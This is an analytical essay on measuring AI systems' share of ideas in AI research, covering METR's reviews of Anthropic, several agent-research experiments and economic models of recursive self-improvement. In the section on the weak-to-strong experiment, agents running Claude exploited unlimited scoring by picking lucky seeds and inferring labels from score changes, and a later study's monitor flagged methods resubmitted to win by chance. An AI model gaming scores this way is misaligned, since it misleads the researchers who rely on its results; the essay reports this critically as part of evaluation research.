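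A single answer matters when few people respond. If 15 researchers chosen at random all say that a model can't replace a junior colleague, that result is still compatible with as many as 18% of the whole staff thinking that it can. The person whose answer is missing may have been unsure, which a company would want to know. Coarse options also lose information. If the only choices are "can replace a researcher" and "can't", a model that proposes half of a team's experiments and one that only fixes bugs would both get "can't".

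METR recommended a larger survey sample, different wording and finer answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers changes METR expected Anthropic to make and mentions that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

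### METR's November assessment

METR then carried out a much longer review from 12 August to 29 October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

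According to Infobae, METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of this acceleration. The 80% is a judgement about what caused research to speed up, not the share of research that AI did. If Claude only wrote code and ran experiments that people had thought of, and this let them test ideas twice as fast, AI could be responsible for nearly all of the acceleration without having contributed any ideas. METR was told that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far, although METR saw signs that these would soon play a larger part.

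METR warned that the benchmarks behind the estimate cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they might overstate the real improvement. They might also overstate improvement in research taste, because a model can improve faster at solving problems that somebody else has defined than at defining problems itself.

Staff estimates were again the weakest evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is different from the company's speed. These problems are also a good reason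 not to estimate AI's share of ideas by polling staff.

According to the list that thezvi quotes, METR had access to internal documents on autonomous research contributions and records attributing progress to specific staff members. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. An investigator could use records like these to trace the most important improvements back to the person or agent who proposed each one. That would be much closer to attributing ideas than anything either company has published.

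The public can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that a precise account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap. The concern is legitimate, since a list of the ideas that worked and who proposed them would be very valuable to a rival. But Anthropic could publish how many of its twenty largest improvements began with a proposal from an AI system without describing any of them.

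McCandlish also read METR's findings as showing that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. This is more specific about ideas than the 26% figure, and it suggests a smaller role for AI. Both can be true if the most valuable improvements mostly come from the three-quarters of the work that Claude doesn't lead, or from the requests that people gave to Claude. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

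METR is the best outside source on this, but it isn't fully independent. Scripps News reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage, which it also uses in its own research. METR depends on the companies' cooperation to see any evidence, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when the report came out. I don't think any of this biased the result in an obvious direction. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which often had several plausible explanations.

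METR separately reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So the company and an outside reviewer with the same private data could disagree about whether a threshold had been reached. A threshold for the share of research decisions made by AI would be harder to apply, because the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a decision.

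### Comparing companies, and checking their figures

Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar measurements regularly, but its figures can't yet be compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic's agents could be producing very few planning tokens even while the company rates work as AI-led, and OpenAI's agents might already reach level 4 on a quarter of their work. The figures don't rule out that the two companies are at the same stage.

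In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a company researcher has since argued that developers should compare how well their models predict the next token in text held back from training. Perplexity is the standard measure of this, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Measuring perplexity requires no judgement about who did what, so it would be useful for tracking the pace of progress but can't show whether people or agents found the improvements.

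*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that new data may not settle disagreements about automated research, because people start from different assumptions about how research works. Two people could accept every figure above and still disagree, one expecting progress to level off because ideas are the bottleneck, the other expecting it to accelerate because experiments are. CSET still thinks better access to indicators would be valuable.

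A measure of who chose the question would at least be relevant to that disagreement. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations roughly the same access as its internal risk teams, and to let them monitor metrics such as the index. These evaluators could draw 200 pieces of work at random from the 26% and check whether a person wrote each request, whether an agent had suggested it beforehand, and whether the supervisor changed anything before approving the result. With a sample of 200, they could estimate the share of requests that came from agents to within about seven percentage points. They could do the same for a sample of abandoned work, and publish the counts without revealing what the projects were about.

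## Experiments in which AI systems proposed, chose and interpreted

In daily work, a researcher can give an agent a remark, a correction or something they heard in a meeting at any moment, and each of these makes the result harder to attribute. An experiment can avoid this by fixing the human role in advance. The organisers decide what people will supply, such as a question, data and a way of scoring the results, and then leave the agents alone. Whatever appears later came from the agents or from the literature they had access to. If the organisers have to step in, they can record when and how.

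Experiments also let researchers count failures. Companies announce the searches that found something, but a study in which agents propose 415 experiments can report the outcome of all 415. However, people make much of their contribution before the study starts, and readers easily overlook it. Someone who picks a question with a clear answer and builds a score to detect it has already made some of the project's most important research decisions.

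### A problem with an automatic score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, that worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and the experiment imitates this with two small models. The weaker model labels examples, for instance by picking the better of two chat replies, and makes many mistakes. The problem is to train the stronger model on these labels so that it does nearly as well as it would with correct labels.

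The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy with the new method − accuracy of the weak model) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct labels − accuracy of the weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% after training on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers worked on the problem for seven days and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The bigger difference is that the people tuned four methods from earlier papers, while the agents started with working code for the known methods and were free to invent new ones. The 0.23 therefore shows how well existing methods worked, not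 what two researchers could have invented.

People also influenced the search by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. Wen and colleagues ran nine more agents without directions, which improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. These agents converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own predictions. The directions seem to have helped mainly by making the agents try different approaches, since agents succeeded with many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues suggest that such research may need diversity more than taste. That is plausible when a test takes a couple of hours and returns a score, but less so for large training runs.

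In a separate trial, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and the agents then did much worse. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and agents that had committed to them couldn't change course after early bad results. In this setting the good ideas came from the experiments, so crediting an idea in a log to whoever wrote the first proposal would miss much of how it formed.

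The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this. Some tried many random seeds (the starting numbers that make two otherwise identical training runs differ) and kept the one that happened to score highest. Some changed a single prediction and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. People therefore still had to decide which results to trust, one of the research decisions that a fixed score was supposed to settle.

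Tests on new material are better evidence. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the human result. Another of the agents' methods worked on maths but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a percentage point, which could be noise. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, so this is weak evidence against it. There is still no evidence, however, that any of the agents' ideas helps at the scale of a commercial model.

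### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

A better comparison would ask people for new ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* for ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of sticking to the truth). They had published the study in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is more accurate, because public benchmarks for measuring all ten failures existed before the agents started.

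For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared survey of the literature and proposed training methods. For up to 48 hours, they tested one method after another on a small model, spending about 30 minutes on each and seeing its score before starting the next. Before running a method, an agent had to write a short paper that gave the method's motivation, its training data and at least five references. The system froze this paper before there were any results, so it is close to a provenance record for the idea.

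The human ideas came from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They could use AI to find papers and polish the text, but the concept had to be their own. Following that rule depends on people remembering correctly where a concept came from.

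The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human result was the best of about four. The people also never saw a score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and improved on the untrained model. An agent whose first attempt failed in the same way could fix it and try again. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison.

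Anthropic's summary of the study reports that agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison needs care because the 85% is an average over the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average over all the proposals from six people. The same summary puts Claude's best method 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which would mean that the best person closed roughly 65% to 70% of the gap without any practice runs.

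Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. They started each of 30 runs from one researcher's idea and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents picked their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

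This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which directions from people made a clear difference. The failures in the later study may have had well-known remedies, in which case a hint from a person would add little. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. On power seeking, 95% used one established family of training methods. The agents in this study were also newer, and they shared a literature survey that the earlier ones didn't have. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems where nobody has published a promising approach.

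An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score by chance. None of the 39 was among the study's reported winners.

In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full training. Sonnet 5 was improving a more capable model, but only on ten behaviours that people had listed, and it tuned the data against the same kind of test that produced the 65% figure.

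### Research questions without a score

Most research questions have no score that rises as the answer improves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the main research questions of two papers that weren't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who had written each paper gave the agent their question without hinting at promising approaches, then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

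One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles a model's training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to AI models, and more for computing power. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

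The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but had no complaint about the engineering. The agents searched the literature, repaired crashed servers and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Both authors also said the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, so the agents were reasonably good at coming up with ideas in this study.

The agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on data tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then concluded that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this inference "a huge leap". In the terms used for the invented project, the agents did well on hypotheses but badly on interpretation,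 and their bad interpretations then determined which experiments they ran.

Both agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the researchers made later. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, where a person with three days left might have started again. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

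Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgment or something else. In a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent made many of the same mistakes, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation. Newer models have since overtaken both of the models tested, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

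### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure directly the small choices about what to do next in research, such as when to abandon an approach. For its June essay, it took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher went off course for a while. Anthropic showed an AI model only the work up to that moment and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the researcher or the AI had suggested the better step.

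Anthropic picked 129 moments where a researcher had chosen badly, and the judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because of how the moments were picked, these results don't show that Mythos Preview has better research taste than Anthropic's researchers.

If two weather forecasters are each right on 80% of days and make their mistakes independently, the second will be right on 80% of the days when the first was wrong, and will seem far better if only those days are counted. Similarly, when an AI model is compared with a person at moments chosen because the person made a mistake, a model that is as good as the person should win well over half the time. Opus 4.5's judgment could therefore be much worse than the researchers', even though it won 51% of the time.

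Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, and it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the AI suggestions only about 20% of the time. Combining the two results gives a rough illustration. If a tenth of the choices in ordinary sessions were detours and the rest were strong moves, Mythos Preview would win about 24% of the time. For it to win half the time, about 68% of the choices would have to be detours. Real sessions also contain many choices that are neither, so these figures aren't estimates.

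The increase from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage could be off by eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The judge's hindsight is a separate problem. The judge had seen where the person's step led, but nobody carried out the AI's suggestion, so it compared a known disappointment with an untested proposal. On the 127 strong moves, this hindsight favoured the person. The 20% result shows that the judge didn't just prefer whatever an AI had written, but it doesn't remove the effect of hindsight. Anthropic could restart some of the sessions from the chosen moment, let an agent follow each suggestion, and compare the results. This would take computing power, but a few dozen restarts would be more convincing than several hundred verdicts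 from the judge.

The sessions also began with a question from a person, and everything the AI model read reached it through that person, so the test measures how well a model continues someone else's investigation. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), models instead choose between two plausible research directions given the same background. This shows which directions the models prefer, but not whether those preferences are good.

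### Ranking experiments and predicting results

One way to avoid hindsight and selection is to run every experiment that an agent proposes, including those it ranks last. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) did this with six models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each time, a model read a recent paper on language processing and proposed five small experiments. For each experiment, it wrote down a hypothesis, a threshold that the result would have to pass, and the probability that it would pass. It then ranked the five. Separate agents tried to run all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results.

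The agents were better at producing worthwhile experiments than at going beyond the original paper. The study counted 194 of their 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. But about 44% of the experiments also appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone, and AI reviewers thought only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight of the teams and single agents that used the four larger models began with the same check of the paper's argument.

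GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two-thirds of the 126 experiments that reviewers thought went beyond the paper and weren't obvious. They also set stricter thresholds, so their sound experiments passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. A company that scored agents by how often their predictions came true would reward the Claude models for proposing safer experiments.

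The evidence on choosing is weaker. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the agent had written down first did about as well. The agent's ranking did three percentage points better than this rule, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15. Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly the order they had written them, so a log showing that an agent "chose" an experiment from its own list may record little more than the order of the list.

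Kanke scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always predicting the average pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, predicted about equally well, so the agents' own reading and searching didn't measurably improve their forecasts.

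This evidence about AI taste is inconclusive. The agents knew that every experiment would run regardless of its ranking, so they may have put little effort into ranking them. The auditors were AI models too, two of which also competed, and they saw the outcomes before rating an experiment's value. No people did the same task, and experienced researchers might not beat 38% either.

Earlier results were worse. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special training, did no better than guessing at which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained much smaller models to make the same kind of choice, using pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Kanke cites this as evidence that models can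 now predict which idea will do better. However, leaderboards mostly contain ideas that someone already thought worth publishing, whereas a researcher choosing an experiment also has to reject many ideas that would never have reached a leaderboard.

### Proposals compared with what people went on to publish

Another way to test taste is to compare AI proposals with the research that people did next. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave agents the literature of four fields of AI up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with papers published in the same fields between January and August 2026. An AI judge checked whether a proposal and a paper had the same problem, motivation, approach and research plan, with more weight on rare matches.

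The 2026 papers rarely matched one another, so Zhong and colleagues used the papers' rate of agreement as the human level. The agents reached about 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. They still fell short when they wrote up to 17 times as many proposals. When agents received a topic, they covered most of the problems and methods people were working on, but combined them differently.

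One example concerns models that use only some of their components, called experts, for each piece of text. Fetching an expert from slow memory causes delays. The human paper retrained the model to reuse experts it had just used. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and added software to predict which experts the model would need next. Both approaches are sensible, and the mismatch between them doesn't show which works better.

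The main weakness of matching as a measure of taste is that a model can agree with the research community by being conventional, and a proposal nobody else had could be a mistake or a discovery. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the study, matched the most human ideas, yet reviewers rated its proposals lowest. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and each was limited to 20 steps, so the 18% figure is probably too low for the best systems.

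The human review is better evidence. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half papers from 2026, without knowing which were which. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | 2026 papers | AI proposals | DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
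| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |

The proposals did worst on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worse still, which is some evidence that the unusual ones were more often mistakes than overlooked opportunities. But the comparison favored the papers, because researchers rarely publish ideas that fail. The ideas in the 2026 papers had mostly survived a test, while nobody had tried the proposals. Reviewers also guessed that a proposal came from an AI in 86% of their reviews, so the review was only partly blind. The ratings may also predict a project's outcome poorly, as the early scores did in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang.

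### Who did what in each study

The table sets out the division of labour. "Agents" covers any AI system that took part as a contestant.

| Study | Set the question | Proposed | Chose what to run | Ran it | Interpreted the results | Judged the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | People, who also gave each agent a vague direction | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents during the search, people afterwards | An automatic score that people designed |
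| Anthropic's next-step test | Anthropic's researchers | The researcher and, separately, an AI model | The researcher | The researcher and Claude, for the researcher's step only | Nobody, for the AI's step | Another Claude model |
| Chen and colleagues | People, who picked the failures and benchmarks | Agents, with 28 people for comparison | Agents, once an AI monitor had approved the code | Agents | Agents during the search, people afterwards | Benchmarks that people picked, and AI-run audits |
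| Kirgis and colleagues | The original authors | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents | The original authors |
| Kanke | Agents, starting from a paper that Kanke picked | Agents | Nobody, because every experiment ran | Other agents | AI reviewers | AI auditors |
| Zhong and colleagues | Agents, within a field and sometimes a topic that they received | Agents | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | An AI judge, and 11 people for a sample |

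Agents had some freedom to choose the question in only two of these studies, and nothing depended on the choice in either. Nobody ran the proposals in *IdeaTaste*, and every experiment in *rTaste* was run regardless of its rank. An agent or person who has to set a question and then spend a limited budget on it faces a harder problem. Kanke suggests giving agents and human researchers the same fixed budget to divide among their own experiments, which would provide the missing human baseline for this kind of choice. The test would also resemble the decision that developers still seem to leave to people. Kanke cites a METR report from May that found no evidence that any of four frontier developers relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

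The agents' clearest successes came where a score that people had designed could check the answer, and their clearest failure came where experts had to read the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some safety research is so hard to supervise that people and agents could both miss the same systematic errors and wrongly believe they had succeeded. If so, an experiment on such a question could attribute every decision correctly and still be wrong about whether the agents had done the research well, because the judges would miss the same errors as the agents.

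### Copied ideas

The ideas credited to agents in the proposals column may belong to people outside the experiment. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by AI systems. Earlier studies had asked whether the ideas seemed novel. The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from one. Researchers who wrote the original papers confirmed these cases.

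The AI-written documents didn't acknowledge their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors missed the copying, since a detector that looks for shared wording can't detect the same method described in new words. With only 50 documents, the true rate of copying could be from about 14% to 37%. The rate may also have changed since the study came out in February 2025, because current systems search the literature more thoroughly. People also borrow without credit, so the figure would be more informative alongside a rate for human proposals that experts had examined in the same way.

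Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about every study that measures novelty by asking a reviewer or a model. In *rTaste*, two AI models used a literature search to decide whether an experiment was new, and they could have missed older work described in different terms.

Borrowing isn't a fault in itself. The agents in the study of alignment failures drew heavily on published methods and had to list their references before seeing any results, so a reader can see what they built on. Gupta and Pruthi's experts could look for the earlier work closest to the winning methods from such a study. If the agent had cited that work, the idea would belong partly to the earlier researchers and partly to the agent that adapted it. If the agent had left it out, the entry under "proposed" would need a different name.

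## How much automated ideas would speed up recursive self-improvement

In most of these experiments, the agents were better at carrying out research than at judging what was worth doing. If that stays true, AI developers could automate nearly all of the execution and still need people to choose what to work on. Research would get faster, but people disagree about how much and whether the speed-up would keep growing.

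### Speeding up only part of the work

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer science for how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on execution (writing code, launching runs, fixing errors) and 10 on deciding what to do, so *s* is 0.9. If agents make execution ten times as fast, it takes 9 days. Deciding still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if execution took no time, the project would take 10 days, so automating execution alone can't speed it up more than tenfold.

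| Speed of execution | Speed of deciding | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Unchanged | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 20 times | Unchanged | 14.5 days | 6.9 times |
| 10 times | 2 times | 14 days | 7.1 times |
| Instant | Unchanged | 10 days | 10 times |
| Instant | 2 times | 5 days | 20 times |

Whether automating execution or decisions saves more time therefore depends on how much a company has already sped up execution. At the start, doubling the speed of execution saves 45 days and doubling the speed of deciding saves five. Once execution is nine times as fast, each takes 10 days, so doubling the speed of either saves the same amount of time. If execution gets faster than that, doubling the speed of deciding saves more.

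The formula assumes that the work stays the same. The real gain could be larger, because researchers can plan one project while agents work on another, and can switch to projects that need a lot of execution and little thought. It could also be smaller, because automation creates new work for people. For example, Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once agents produced more code. The formula also covers only how long decisions take, not how good they are.

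### When computing power limits the number of experiments

Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a month, the most its computing power allows, and 2% of them lead to an improvement. That makes 20 improvements a month. Faster coding would not raise that number, but choosing experiments well enough to double the success rate to 4% would raise it to 40.

Faster coding would help a company that had computing power to spare. If its researchers could only write the code for 600 experiments a month, they would find 12 improvements. Agents could raise that to 1,000 experiments and 20 improvements, but coding any faster would not help further.

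Agents can also get around the limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If they halve it, the company can run 2,000 experiments and find 40 improvements without choosing experiments any better. Anthropic tests a similar skill by asking its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already tuned the code behind large training runs, and a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

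A 2% success rate leaves more room for improvement, but the rate is a crude measure of research taste. A team could double it by testing safer ideas with smaller gains. Since a few ideas often account for most of the progress, 40 safe improvements might be worth less than 20 that include one major discovery.

### When feedback becomes self-sustaining

These examples describe a single speed-up. In recursive self-improvement, a better model also helps to build the next one, while further improvements usually become harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the two effects in a "reproduction number". When it is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In the simplest version of this model, raising the baseline productivity of research speeds up progress without changing whether the number is above 1, so a company could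 work ten times as fast without its improvements compounding.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to put numbers on the feedback. They ask when AI progress would accelerate with no growth in human labour or computing power. Their loop has three links. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort makes algorithms more efficient. Progress accelerates by itself if

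return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate them as follows:

- The return to research is about 1. The computing power needed for a given capability has fallen to about a third each year, and research effort has roughly tripled each year.
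- The capability gained from efficiency is about 6.5. This comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
- The effort gained from capability is the factor with almost no data. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

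Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate this last factor. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

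This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times a year that covers the whole process of building a model, not just initial training. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below their 9%. But effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would push the threshold back up.

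The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points may be worth more. In Anthropic's informal Slack polls, which are weak evidence, staff reported twice the productivity gain from the company's best internal model as from Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would reach the 15% threshold if the internal model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, but its score isn't public. Research effort also includes the computing power for experiments, not just each person's output.

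### Where ideas enter the calculation

Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the missing factor another way, by treating a more capable model as a larger number of agents. Older estimates imply that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more agents. To convert this into a gain in research effort, they multiply the corresponding exponent (0.15 to 0.3) by the share of the research budget spent on running agents.

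At the top of that range, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running agents to reach the threshold, and at the bottom it couldn't reach it at all. No company publishes the share of its research budget that goes to running agents, though OpenAI reported in July that the part of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Ideas could change this calculation. A thousand copies of an agent can write more code than a hundred, but if they share the same poor judgement, they will choose similarly poor experiments. A model with better judgement would choose better experiments, which adding copies can't achieve, so one ECI point could be worth much more than 35% more agents. The range comes from a 2023 study, done before agents did much research, of how companies can trade training compute for inference compute (the computing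 power used to run a trained model).

The paper also lists a lack of taste among the reasons the feedback might weaken. If AI can help with only some parts of research, human labour limits the rest. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps that each use half of its computing power, and agents can improve only one. Even if they reduce that step's computing power to zero, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, much as in Amdahl's law.

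Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, makes a similar distinction. Agents can cheaply try many variations of a prompt or of the software around a model. In pre-training, the long initial stage of training, testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive, so progress may depend on careful human thought.

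Two of the nine economists behind the larger paper, both at METR, described their calibration as "very loose" and meant as a first draft (METR research note, 2026). They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck was not overwhelming.

### Models that separate taste from coding

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes the clearest case for the importance of ideas. It treats research taste and coding as separate skills. It starts from an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, and predicts how long it would take to reach an AI with the taste of the best human researcher. The project's forecasters expect better taste to be the main driver of any explosion in software progress, and further coding improvements to matter less as computing power for experiments runs short.

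The core of the model is

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on experiment compute (raised to the power 0.65) and coding labour (raised to the power 0.5, because ten coders working in parallel achieve less than ten times as much as one). With those two terms written as *E* and *L*, and a weight *α* between 0 and 1,

throughput = [α·E^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

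*ρ* is about −0.155, so compute and coding labour can partly replace each other, but a shortage of either holds research back. If they start with equal weight, ten times as much coding labour raises throughput about 1.7-fold, and 100 times as much raises it about 2.9-fold. The model then multiplies the result by research taste, which is 1 for the median human researcher and 3.7 for one at the 99.9th percentile. Replacing the median researcher's choices with those of the 99.9th-percentile researcher would therefore do more than 100 times as much coding labour.

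This comparison is uncertain because the forecasters' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold. At the lower end, coding would hardly matter, while at the upper end it could speed up research enormously before AI had any research taste. The forecasters acknowledge that only some of their values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

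The model also has a condition for progress that accelerates through taste alone. With *S* for the efficiency of the software, the rate at which *S* improves is

S^(1 − β) × research effort

where a larger *β* means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. Suppose that each doubling of *S* brings *m* doublings of taste, while compute and coding stay fixed. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to S^(m − β), so it rises if *m* is greater than *β*. If *m* exceeds *β* by 0.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If *m* falls short by 0.2, each takes about 15% longer.

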